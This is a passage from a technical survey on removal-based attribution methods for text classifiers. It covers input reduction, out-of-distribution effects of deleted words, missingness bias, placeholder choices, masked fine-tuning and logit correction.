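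No fixed number of samples is therefore enough for every text. As a rule, halving the random error takes four times as many samples. A direct check is to run the method twice with different random draws and distrust any ranking that the second run does not reproduce. This check has to compare the rankings themselves, because the average difference between scores can be small even when the rankings disagree. In the Yelp test, the average squared difference for KernelSHAP with 25 samples rounded to zero, although its rankings were almost unrelated.

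Yang and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the scores directly from the text, using reviews they had already explained with permutation sampling. This model took less than 0.05 seconds per review and always gave the same scores for the same text. Those scores can still be wrong, however, and each new classifier needs its own set of explained examples, about 5,000 in their experiments.

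### Scoring phrases and interactions

A single score per word hides how the words work together. "Great" gets 0.225 and "not" gets 0.20, so a reader of the two explanations could not tell that one pair is redundant and the other works only jointly. To see the difference, we can subtract the effects of adding each word alone from the effect of adding both:

interaction = *u*(both) − *u*(first only) − *u*(second only) + *u*(neither)

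This gives 0.95 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.50 = −0.45 for "great" and "wonderful", and 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.50 = 0.40 for "not" and "bad". A negative number means the words overlap, and a positive one means they reinforce each other. In a real text the result depends on which other words are present, so interaction indices average it over many sets of other words, much as the Shapley value does for single tokens. Interaction indices need even more computation than Shapley values, since a 120-token review has 7,140 pairs, and methods for large models search only for the few interactions that matter.

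Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, wanted scores for whole phrases. They point out that leave-one-out gives "interesting" a negative score in a review that calls a film "not interesting", because the review becomes less negative without the word. That score is correct for the sentence, but it does not show that "interesting" is positive and that "not" reverses it. Measuring the reversal requires a score for "interesting" that does not depend on its neighbours.

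Jin and colleagues' method, sampling-and-occlusion, scores a phrase while varying the words around it. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", a language model generates sets of replacements for the neighbouring words. For each set, the classifier runs once with "very" and once with padding, a filler token, in its place. The score is the average difference between the two outputs. Jin and colleagues used 20 sets of replacements for 10 neighbouring words, so each phrase took 40 runs. Scoring larger and larger phrases shows where the sentiment changes. In one negative review, the method marked "a breath of fresh air" as positive.

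For a BERT sentiment classifier, the phrase scores correlated at 0.66 with people's sentiment ratings, compared with 0.41 for leave-one-out. For an older LSTM classifier, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.49. These results are mainly evidence of plausibility, because people rated how positive each phrase is, not how the classifier used it. A method that removes the influence of the surrounding words has an advantage in such a test. The negative score from leave-one-out may better explain what "interesting" did in this particular review.

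Anchors looks for a small set of words that keeps the prediction the same when other words change, rather than giving each word a score. In Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Anchors* (2018), the set for "This movie is not bad" is "not" and "bad". As long as both stay, the prediction remains positive in at least 95 percent of the altered copies. The search adds one word at a time until the set passes this threshold. The original design replaces the other words with similar ones, but Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau found in *A Sea of Words* (2022) that the released software by default replaces each with an "unknown" token half the time. Redundancy also affects Anchors, because if either "great" or "wonderful" is enough to keep the prediction, the search can stop at one and leave out the other.

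### Copies with half the words missing

All these ways of handling combinations except sampling-and-occlusion depend on the model's output for text with many words missing. LIME removes about half of the distinct words on average, because every number of removals is equally likely. Permutation sampling runs the model on texts of every length from empty to full, and KernelSHAP gives nearly empty copies the same high weight as nearly complete ones. Leave-one-out, by contrast, keeps 119 tokens of a 120-token review.

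With half its words removed, "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" might become "bonehead comedy of". A classifier trained on whole sentences still returns a probability for this fragment, and that probability enters the fit or the average like any other output. Drawing more samples makes the scores steadier, but they still average over the same kind of fragments. Pham and colleagues note that LIME's copies often contain large grammatical errors, and they tested a version in which BERT fills the gaps.

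## Why can an altered sentence give a misleading score?

A classifier isn't trained to handle broken sentences, so its output for an out-of-distribution fragment such as "bonehead comedy of" may reflect the strangeness of the text as well as the missing words.

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, illustrate the problem with an imagined sentiment classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly rates "It 's a masterpiece." as positive. Suppose it gives the full sentence a 0.98 probability of being positive, and any ungrammatical sentence 0.10. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It 's a .", so the word scores 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. Deleting "a" also breaks the grammar, so "a" gets the same score. In a negative review, the same behaviour makes scores too low. If the probability of "negative"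 is 0.97 for the full review and 0.90 for any ungrammatical version, even "dreadful" scores only 0.07. All these scores reflect the classifier's response to bad grammar, but a user who sees only the scores cannot tell that.

### Questions cut down to one or two words

A model may also stay confident on a strange input when the remaining text no longer supports any answer, which can hide the loss of information. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a procedure called input reduction, which scores every word, deletes the lowest-scoring one, and repeats this on the shortened text as long as the model's prediction stays the same. If the scores identify the words the model needs, the remaining words should look like the evidence for its answer.

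Feng and colleagues tried this on three tasks, using a neural network designed for each. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by marking a passage in a paragraph. In SNLI, it predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a photograph. They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence. To save time, they calculated the scores from gradients, and they report that this picked the same words for removal as leave-one-out. To find the shortest possible text, they also used beam search, which tries removing several of the lowest-scored words at each step instead of only the lowest.

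On average, 2.27 words remained in SQuAD, 1.50 in SNLI and 2.30 in VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. One SQuAD paragraph describes how Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

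People could not do the same. On 200 SQuAD questions that the model had answered correctly, people's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers, fell from 80.58 with the full questions to 31.72 with the shortened ones. Feng and colleagues also asked people to choose between each shortened question and one cut at random to the same length. People preferred the question that wasn't cut at random only 53.70 percent of the time, so the surviving words looked almost random to them.

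In another SQuAD example, the paragraph says that before the Super Bowl, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. Asked "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the model correctly chose Stanford. "Broncos" was removed first because it had the lowest score. Without it, nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence barely changed, going from 0.90 to 0.92 for the start of the answer and from 0.89 to 0.88 for the end. Both were at least 0.90 when the question had been reduced to "Where did practice Super?"

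Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the model, and argue that leave-one-out would correctly show that it neglects "Broncos". But the low score proves only that the model can reach this answer without the word. The model may still use the team's name when the question contains one. Changing "Broncos" to "Panthers" would test this. If the answer then changed to San Jose State, the model would be using the name, and deleting it would have hidden this by causing the model to give a default answer.

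The scores can also change abruptly. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the highest leave-one-out score to the lowest after only the least important word was removed. Some of these changes are legitimate. In the earlier review with "great" and "wonderful", deleting one word leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the other word's score from 0 to 0.45, because the prediction now depends on the word that remains. A shift in the scores therefore does not prove that anything is wrong with the model, but scores apply to one exact text and may not hold after even an unimportant word is removed.

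### Overconfidence and a partial cure

Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence. Standard training rewards a model for giving the correct answer as much probability as possible, and every training example has a correct answer. The model therefore never learns to lower its confidence on inputs that justify no answer. Overtraining doesn't seem to be the cause, although it can make models more confident. When Feng and colleagues repeated input reduction on versions of the SQuAD model saved throughout training, the early versions gave similar results.

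Their remedy is further training that also uses the shortened inputs. It maximises this sum:

Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*) + λ Σ *H*(*f*(*y* | *x̃*))

The first part is the usual reward for giving a high probability to the correct answer *y* for an ordinary input *x*. In the second part, *x̃* is a shortened input and *H* is entropy, which is highest when the model gives every answer the same probability. λ sets the weight of the second part and was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI.

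After this training, input reduction had to stop earlier. The average length of the shortened text rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words in SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 in SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 in VQA, while accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People also found most of the new shortened inputs easier:

| Task | People's score, full input | Shortened, before the remedy | Shortened, after the remedy |
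|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| SNLI, "follows" | 76.40 | 27.66 | 32.37 |
| SNLI, "neither" | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.50 |
| SNLI, "contradicts" | 76.20 | 60.60 | 63.90 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 51.85 |

Part of the gain probably comes from the extra words, since a five-word question is easier to answer than a two-word one. But on SQuAD, people now preferred the shortened questions to random ones of the same length 62.75 percent of the time, up from 53.70, and length cannot explain that increase. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this benefit, and input reduction still cut the text as short as before.

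### Do later models still behave this way?

BERT and similar models were a good test of the overconfidence explanation, because earlier studies had found that their confidence matches their accuracy better than older networks' confidence does. If the explanation were right, input reduction should leave them with longer and more sensible questions.

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, cut SQuAD questions from an average of 11.54 tokens to 2.32 for BERT and 2.65 for XLNet, a similar model. In 85 percent of cases, BERT was more confident with the shortened question than with the full one. The most common shortened question, at 40 percent, was empty, which means the paragraph alone was enough to produce the same answer.

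However, models trained on other collections of questions did much better with the surviving words than with words chosen at random. The improvement closed 46.6 percent of the gap between random words and the full questions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the fragments contain signals that are useful to models but meaningless to people. When they tried a simplified version of the entropy remedy, F1 on other datasets fell by an average of 2.7 points. These results support Feng and colleagues' observation more than their explanation of it.

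RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, is also confident about meaningless text. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) deleted the lower-scored half of the tokens in each input, and the model kept its label for 69 to 83 percent of inputs, depending on the dataset. This alone is not a fault, because deleting truly unimportant words should leave the label unchanged. The model's confidence is harder to defend, because it averaged between 92 and 99 percent across all the ways they destroyed a text's meaning, including shuffling the words.

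Recent large models still tend to answer when essential information is missing. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. They deleted one example from each puzzle, either at random or because it was the only source of a word the questions required, and told the models to answer "N/A" if the information was insufficient. Over 106 altered puzzles, the deletion never led GPT-5.4 to abstain. It led Gemini 3 Flash to abstain twice and Claude Sonnet 4.6 21 times, and Claude did so about as often after random deletions as after targeted ones.

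This resembles the "Broncos" case, but the evidence is less clear. The models may have inferred a missing word from related forms, or seen the published puzzles during training. A model's output may also not show what happens inside it. The 2025 paper *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but still fail to decline unsolvable ones. A removal method that measures only the final answer would miss that internal signal.

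Models do not always keep their answers when text is removed. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes a search that cut an average of 65.3 percent of the characters from prompts containing worked examples without changing the substance of the output. More could be cut for larger models. But when Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, used a fixed rule to cut questions down to nouns and numbers, the accuracy of eight models fell sharply. Input reduction is also a search for fragments on which a model keeps its answer, so it shows that misleading fragments exist, but not how common they are among the random fragments that LIME and Shapley methods use.

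### Lost information or a strange input?

Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain because of this problem. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) summarises their argument that when a model does worse on altered inputs, we cannot tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar kind of input.

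Hase and colleagues reply that, for a given trained model, replacing part of the input unambiguously caused the change in prediction. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model. Since the aim is to explain the original model, they consider Hooker and colleagues' argument too weak.

The score correctly measures the effect of the whole edit, but the edit both removes a word and makes the text strange, and users read the score as the effect of removing the word only. The two effects can be partly separated without retraining. In Harbecke and Alt's example, one could replace "masterpiece" with "classic". If the probability of "positive" stays at 0.98 for "It 's a classic." but falls to 0.10 for "It 's a .", the classifier does not need the word "masterpiece", and the low value comes from the gap. Marginalisation averages over many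 such substitutes.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, separated the two effects in another way, using tasks like SNLI. When they removed all the nouns, large language models drifted towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 87 percent of the items in one dataset, up from 52 percent with the nouns included. To correct for this, they subtracted each answer's average score over all the items before picking the highest-scoring answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had appeared to keep only 22 percent of its above-chance accuracy, but the correction raised the figure to 49 percent. For GPT-4o, the correction reduced the loss of accuracy from 28.2 to 20.9 points, so about a quarter of the apparent loss came from the drift.

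These results support Hooker and colleagues' worry, because a fall in accuracy did mix two effects. They also show that the two effects can be partly separated, even for a fixed model. However, the correction only removes a drift that all the items share. Attribution scores explain individual sentences, so a model's bad reaction to one particular broken sentence can still distort them.

### What readers expect a score to mean

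Hase and colleagues object to out-of-distribution inputs for a different reason. They argue that readers expect an attribution score to reflect how the model learned from data to treat a word as evidence. The model had no data from which to learn about unfamiliar inputs, so its output depends more on factors such as the random seed and what they call the model prior. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and the prior is the set of assumptions that the model's designers built in. They call an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, when it conveys something other than what people expect.

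They give an extreme example. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary, and then explains its predictions by replacing each word with BERT's mask token, the placeholder for a hidden word. Every altered input is now the same lone mask token, so the score of any word is:

score = *f*(word) − *f*(mask token)

The mask token never appeared in the dictionary, so the classifier learned no sentiment for it. Suppose two classifiers trained with different seeds both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask token 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. "Wonderful" then scores 0.45 with the first classifier and 0.05 with the second. The classifiers may produce very different explanations even if they agree on every word in the dictionary.

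The example is sound, but it has limits. Within each classifier, the same number is subtracted from every word's probability, so the ranking of the words doesn't change. The size of the scores becomes arbitrary, and so does the sign for some words. The mask token also appeared many times in BERT's original training, before BERT was made into a classifier, so BERT's response to it is not purely a matter of chance. Hase and colleagues propose an account of what readers expect but do not test it on readers.

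On longer texts, Longpre and colleagues compared the words that survived input reduction in models trained with different seeds. The overlap was 57.1 percent, compared with 13.8 percent for words chosen at random. Between BERT and XLNet, it was 29.8 percent. So the seed affects which words survive, and the choice of model seems to affect this more, but neither makes the result arbitrary. Feng and colleagues also found that a second model with a different design made the same prediction for 81.3 percent of shortened SNLI sentences. Models seem to learn much of their response to fragments from the data, at least when the fragments consist of ordinary words.

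These figures aren't conclusive, because seeds also affect predictions on ordinary inputs. Hase and colleagues' argument requires seeds to have a larger effect on altered inputs, and an overlap between shortened questions can't show that. They propose including altered inputs in training, so that the model learns from data how to respond to them.

### Missingness bias

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by removing inputs, regardless of what information they held. It can be measured over a whole dataset. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show it in a brain-scan classifier that correctly detects a tumour in the full image. Blacking out irrelevant regions changes its prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

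To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues remove each part of every input with a fixed probability and count how often the model predicts each class. Let *p*(*c*) be the share of ordinary inputs that the model assigns to class *c*, and *q*(*c*) the share of altered inputs. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares:

missingness bias = *D*ₖₗ(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*c*) × ln[ *q*(*c*) / *p*(*c*) ]

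The sum runs over all classes. If a classifier labels half of the full reviews and half of the altered ones negative, the bias is zero. If it instead labels 90 percent of the altered reviews negative, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5), or about 0.37. Sridhar and colleagues reduce this bias with MCal, a simple correction to the model's outputs. They also warn that people can deliberately build models that look harmless when tested this way.

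Scores can be unsound even when the value is zero. If removal changes equal numbers of predictions from positive to negative and from negative to positive, the shares stay the same, even if many predictions have changed. The measure also does not capture changes in confidence that leave the predicted class the same, such as a fall from 0.99 to 0.60, which would greatly affect an attribution score.

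A high value also doesn't always mean that the model is at fault. Suppose 60 percent of reviews are positive and a classifier labels all of them correctly. If every word is missing, its best guess is "positive" each time. The measure is then ln(1 / 0.6), or about 0.51, which is higher than for the classifier that called 90 percent of altered reviews negative. The measure can be high either because the model sensibly guesses based on how common each class is or because missing words distort its predictions.

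## Can a better placeholder, or training on altered inputs, remove the distortion?

The size of the distortion depends partly on what the removal operator leaves in the gap. Changing the operator takes little work, so it makes sense to try that before retraining the model or correcting its outputs.

### What the model receives in place of a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. BERT, an early one, adds a position vector to each token vector, so the network's input for "comedy" is different when it is the fourth word of a sentence than when it is the third. Many newer models instead use the distance between two tokens when computing attention, which averages information from the tokens using weights that add up to one. The removal operators interfere with these steps in different ways.

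Deleting "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" moves "comedy" from fourth place to third and shifts every later word too. Nothing marks where the word was removed. Replacing the word's embedding with a zero vector keeps the other words in place, but BERT still adds the position vector, so the other tokens attend to a position with no word, which never happens in ordinary text.

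Some placeholders are tokens that the model already has for other purposes. The padding token fills out shorter texts so that all the texts in a batch have equal length. It normally sits outside the text, and the software blocks attention to it, so a padding token in mid-sentence with attention allowed is unfamiliar to the model. The unknown token stands for strings that the tokenizer cannot represent. It was common in older models with a fixed list of words, but BERT seldom needs it because it splits rare words into parts. The mask token appears in BERT's original training, but Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that this training hides only a small share of the tokens, while a removal method may mask anything up to the whole text. They also expect a model to forget much about the mask token when it is trained further as a classifier,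 because that training normally contains no masks.

Blocked attention sets the weight of the removed position to zero and rescales the other weights so that they sum to 1. If a token's attention weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The remaining words keep their original positions.

Models that only predict the next token lack some of these options:

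| Operator | What the model receives | Available in next-token models? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text, with later words moved | Yes |
| Zero vector | A position without a word | Yes, with access to the network |
| Padding token | Filler inside the text | Sometimes |
| Unknown token | A sign for an unreadable string | Often not, since many tokenizers can spell out any string |
| Mask token | A sign for a hidden word | Not normally |
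| Blocked attention | The remaining words, at their old positions | Yes, with access to the network |

Users of an online interface can delete words or replace them with an ordinary string. Sridhar and colleagues used "UNKWORDS" with Llama-3.1-8B, a next-token model. The tokenizer treats this string as normal text, and the model hasn't been trained to treat it as a gap. For models that follow instructions, Madsen and colleagues suggest telling the model that the text may contain redactions and marking each gap with the word "REDACTED" in brackets.

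### Which operator costs the least accuracy?

Hase and colleagues compared five operators: deletion, the zero vector, the mask token, blocked attention and marginalisation over substitute words. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers, each with a different random seed, on each of two datasets, SNLI (sentence pairs) and SST-2 (a two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank). Then they removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random, using the same tokens for every operator, and measured how far accuracy fell.

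The mask token and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. The better of these two beat the third-best operator by up to 1.61 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.48 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, deletion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocked attention did, and the zero vector lowered BERT's by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. Marginalisation was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator.

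This last result is surprising because marginalisation is supposed to produce the most natural text, but the comparison was unequal. For the other four operators, Hase and colleagues drew ten random sets of tokens to remove from each text and took a majority vote over the ten predictions. Marginalisation ran more than ten times slower, so they used only one set for it, without a vote. When 80 percent of the tokens are missing, a given token has an 89 percent chance of appearing in at least one of ten copies, but only a 20 percent chance of appearing in a single copy. Voting also cancels errors. If a two-class model were right on 70 percent of single copies and its errors were independent, a vote over ten copies would be right about 90 percent of the time. Errors on copies of the same text are not independent, so the true gain must be smaller, but it could account for much of the 10 points.

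Hase and colleagues remove the same tokens with each operator, so they attribute any difference in accuracy to how far out-of-distribution the operator makes the text. This is reasonable for the mask token, blocked attention and the zero vector, which leave the other words in place and add none. It is less convincing for deletion, which also hides where the gaps were. Deleting "just" from "not just good" gives "not good", while a mask token would show that something stood between the two words. Because "not good" is a normal phrase with a different meaning, a model's mistake on it need not come from out-of-distribution text.

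Accuracy is least suitable for judging substitute words. If BERT fills the gap in "It 's a ___." with "disaster", the result is an ordinary sentence, and a classifier is right to call it negative, but this counts as an error if the original review was labelled positive. Accuracy also misses changes in probability that leave the predicted class the same, and attribution scores consist of such changes. High accuracy doesn't prove that an input is familiar to the model either, since Feng and colleagues' models gave the same answers after questions were cut to one or two words.

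The experiment therefore supports treating the mask token and blocked attention as safer than deletion or the zero vector, but only for ordinary BERT-style classifiers of short texts (those tested averaged about 24 tokens). It provides little evidence about marginalisation.

A later comparison by Sridhar and colleagues extends part of this to a next-token model, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model multiple-choice questions from two medical collections, MedQA and MedMCQA, removed between 0 and 90 percent of the words, and measured missingness bias, the shift in how often the model chose each answer. On MedQA the bias was 0.161 with the "UNKWORDS" string, 0.150 with deletion and 0.027 with blocked attention. On MedMCQA the values were 0.189, 0.259 and 0.140. Blocked attention again produced the least bias, but on MedMCQA the bias was only about a quarter lower than with the string.

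### Training on thinned copies

If altered inputs cause trouble because the model wasn't trained on them, one option is to add them to the training data. Hase and colleagues call this counterfactual training. For every input in a batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of its tokens. The copy has the same label as the full text, even when the words that justified the label are gone.

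With enough data and a flexible enough model, training on thinned copies would move the output for a fragment towards the share of positive labels among all texts that could have left that fragment. Suppose 100 thinned copies contain only the words "the film", and 70 of them come from positive reviews. The average loss on these copies is smallest when the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.70. That share gives a clear meaning to *u*(*S*), the output when only the tokens in *S* remain, on which leave-one-out and Shapley values depend. Feng and colleagues' entropy remedy instead rewards equal probabilities for every shortened input, whatever evidence remains.

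On SNLI, counterfactual training raised BERT's accuracy on texts with tokens removed by up to 22.9 points. It also eliminated most of the differences between removal methods. The largest remaining difference was 2.23 points, between blocked attention and the zero vector with 80 percent of tokens removed. Hase and colleagues therefore consider deletion, the mask token and blocked attention all acceptable after this training. They did not try counterfactual training with marginalisation because it would have been too slow.

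The cost in accuracy on complete texts was small:

| Dataset | Standard training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 | 85.08 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 | 73.76 |
| FEVER | 89.66 | 89.72 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 | 57.35 |
| SST-2 | 92.89 | 92.43 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 | 67.76 |

The average loss is 0.7 points. Models with counterfactual training nevertheless looked harder to explain. Hase and colleagues generated random sets of tokens and kept the set with the best comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence when those tokens are missing. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best sets lowered the standard model's confidence by 55.78 points and the retrained model's by only 31.62. On SNLI, the best sets' sufficiency, where lower is better, was −1.54 for the standard model and 15.38 for the retrained one.

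Hase and colleagues explain this by noting that altered text is unfamiliar to a standard model. The model's confidence jumps towards 0 or 1 on such text, so a search easily finds tokens whose removal has a large effect. They warn against preferring the standard model for its good scores, because those scores partly reflect behaviour that nobody trained into it. A comprehensiveness score thus depends on how the model reacts to removed tokens as well as on the quality of the explanation, so comparing such scores across models is risky.

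### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues developed this idea into a way of testing explanations. Tests that remove tokens step by step go from a full text to an empty one, so the model has to handle every degree of masking. Masked fine-tuning leaves half of each training batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, it picks a random rate between 0 and 100 percent and masks that share of the tokens at random. The unmasked half preserves the model's normal performance. When they masked every training text instead, accuracy on full texts fell and training often became unstable.

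They applied the method to RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets and found no general loss of accuracy on full texts. Training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. It also failed in some runs with the larger version of RoBERTa on two artificial reasoning tasks.

One of their checks masks every token, leaving the model with only the length of the text. The model should then do at least as well as always picking the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than this baseline after ordinary training but matched it after masked fine-tuning.

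They also tested whether masked texts were strange to the model, without using accuracy. The test records the values inside the network for validation texts masked at random, as in training, and builds a distribution for each value. It then measures how unusual a new masked text's values are under those distributions and combines the results into one p-value, which is small if values that unusual would rarely arise by chance. This matters because masking by attribution score removes particular words, and masking all the sentiment words in a review may be stranger than masking words at random. After masked fine-tuning, texts masked in order of their scores consistently passed.

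Passing the statistical test means only that no difference was detected, which does not prove that an input is familiar. On BoolQ, even the model with ordinary training unexpectedly seemed to handle masks, possibly because the training set was too small to make it lose this ability. On one reasoning task, the test also unexpectedly rejected fully masked texts, although the model's accuracy on them was normal. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the reference data, which contained very few fully masked examples.

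A model that can handle masks can be used to test whether scores for its own predictions are faithful. The test masks the highest-scored tokens, say 10 percent of the text, recomputes the scores on the remaining text, masks the next 10 percent, and continues until every token is masked. Scores are faithful to the extent that accuracy falls faster than it does under random masking. Recomputing the scores accounts for redundant words, because once "great" is masked, "wonderful" gets its full score and is masked next.

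On SST-2, masking words by their leave-one-out scores gave an average accuracy 51.6 points lower than masking words at random. With scores that didn't distinguish words supporting the label from words opposing it, the gap was 16.6 points. Much of the larger gap arises because masking only the supporting words leaves the opposing ones in place, which can make the model predict the wrong class.

Madsen and colleagues also conclude that masked fine-tuning makes leave-one-out more faithful. They are probably right, because the training removes a known source of error, but they did not test this directly by measuring the same scores on models without masked fine-tuning. They argue that this comparison would be invalid because the test itself relies on masking.

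A model can also be trained to handle gaps long before fine-tuning. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input the explanation uses, or if its training explicitly prepared it for such inputs in some other way. They call this condition validity. They point out that standard next-token training does not usually include masking, so placeholder-based scores for most current models fail the condition.

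Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets this requirement by learning to write text by filling in masked tokens. For each training text, the procedure draws a rate *t* between 0 and 1, masks each token with probability *t*, and trains the model to restore the missing tokens. The model therefore learns what a mask means at every rate from the beginning of training. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. We can't tell from that comparison how much masking alone lowers performance, because the model also has extra parts that tie its predictions to named concepts.

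*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds a second condition, agreement, under which the scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input. Masking words in training does not guarantee agreement. Even if a model handles every gap perfectly, leave-one-out can still give redundant words such as "great" and "wonderful" scores of 0 each, and a reader who added up the scores would wrongly expect no change from removing both.

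### Correcting the outputs

Retraining requires access to the weights and, for large models, a great deal of computation. Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, leaves the model alone and adjusts its logits, the numbers that it turns into class probabilities. If *z* is the list of logits for an altered input, the corrected list is:

*R*(*z*) = *Wz* + *b*

For *m* classes, *W* is a table of *m* × *m* numbers that rescales and mixes the logits, and *b* is a list of *m* numbers that shifts them. Together they define an affine transformation with *m*² + *m* adjustable numbers, or 6 for two classes and 20 for four.

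Suppose a sentiment classifier adds 2 to the logit for "negative" whenever words are missing. If a shortened review gets logits of 1 for "positive" and 2 for "negative", the classifier gives it a 0.27 probability of being positive. Correcting for this by subtracting 2 from the "negative" logit raises that probability to 0.73.

To find *W* and *b*, Sridhar and colleagues collect pairs consisting of a full input *x* and an altered version *x′*. They minimise the average of this loss over the pairs:

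loss = −ln(probability of class *c* under the corrected logits *R*(*f*(*x′*)))

Here *f* gives the model's logits, and *c* is the class the model chose for the full input, so the method needs no correct labels. If *r* denotes the corrected logits, the loss can also be written as ln(Σ exp(*r*ₖ)) − *r*꜀, where the sum runs over all classes. The first term is convex in the logits, meaning its graph curves upwards like a bowl, and the second is linear. The loss is also convex in *W* and *b*, because the corrected logits depend linearly on them, and it remains convex when averaged over the pairs.

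Training on a convex loss can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest value, so the usual iterative methods approach the lowest loss that any affine correction can reach. Training took no more than 5 seconds in Sridhar and colleagues' timed runs. Convexity does not guarantee that the best affine correction is good enough.

The bias grows with the share of missing words, so Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate correction for each removal rate, in steps of 10 percent for text, and use the one closest to the input at hand. With this set of corrections, missingness bias in Llama-3.1-8B almost disappeared:

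| Treatment | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| "UNKWORDS" string, no correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Model retrained on altered inputs | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Each logit rescaled and shifted separately | 0.095 | 0.113 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.0090 |

Oddly, retraining did worse than MCal, even though retraining can change everything in the model and MCal only adds about 20 numbers at the end. Sridhar and colleagues suspect that MCal did better because it has a separate correction for each removal rate, while the retrained model had to handle all rates at once. A single MCal correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining. The failure of retraining on MedQA also seems at odds with the large gains Hase and colleagues got from it, though they used smaller models and measured accuracy.

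The near-zero values are weaker evidence about explanations because MCal's training objective is close to the measure used to test it. Its loss pulls the predictions for altered inputs towards the classes chosen for full inputs, and missingness bias measures how far the shares of those classes differ between full and altered inputs. The target is also a class rather than a probability, so a review that the model rated 0.55 positive gets the same target as one it rated 0.99, even though attribution scores depend on such differences.

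The form of the correction also limits its effect on scores. In leave-one-out with two classes, a pure shift changes the log-odds of every shortened text by the same amount, so it can turn a positive score negative but cannot change the ranking of the words. For long texts it may do almost nothing, because when one word out of 120 is removed, the closest available correction is the one for a removal rate of zero. LIME and Shapley methods could benefit more, since they combine outputs from texts with very different shares of missing words.

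Sridhar and colleagues measured an improvement in LIME and SHAP explanations after the correction, but only for brain scans. For text, they give an example in which GPT-4o-mini answers a MedQA question with four drugs as the options. After the correction, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria", which means blood in the urine and is a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs, and less to "suprapubic", which only names a part of the body. A doctor might find the new explanation more convincing, which is evidence of plausibility, and Sridhar and colleagues call for expert review and further tests of faithfulness. The example does show that MCal can work through an online interface if it returns logits or equivalent scores, which some interfaces do not.

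### Is it still the same model?

Hase and colleagues argue against Hooker and colleagues that a model familiar with altered inputs would be a different model. The same objection applies to Hase and colleagues' own remedy. Someone who wants to know why a bank's classifier rejected an application learns little from a retrained classifier that the bank does not use.

Two models with similar accuracy can reach the same predictions for different reasons, so an explanation of the retrained model may not apply to the original. Suppose a classifier relies on "great" and ignores "wonderful". If it is retrained on reviews with words removed, "great" will often be missing, and the model can learn to use "wonderful" instead. In a review with both words, deleting "great" might lower the original model's confidence by 0.45 but leave the retrained model's unchanged. Each explanation would be correct for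 its own model. Li and colleagues saw such a change when they removed the most important position in the word vectors and retrained the networks, which then relied most on another position.

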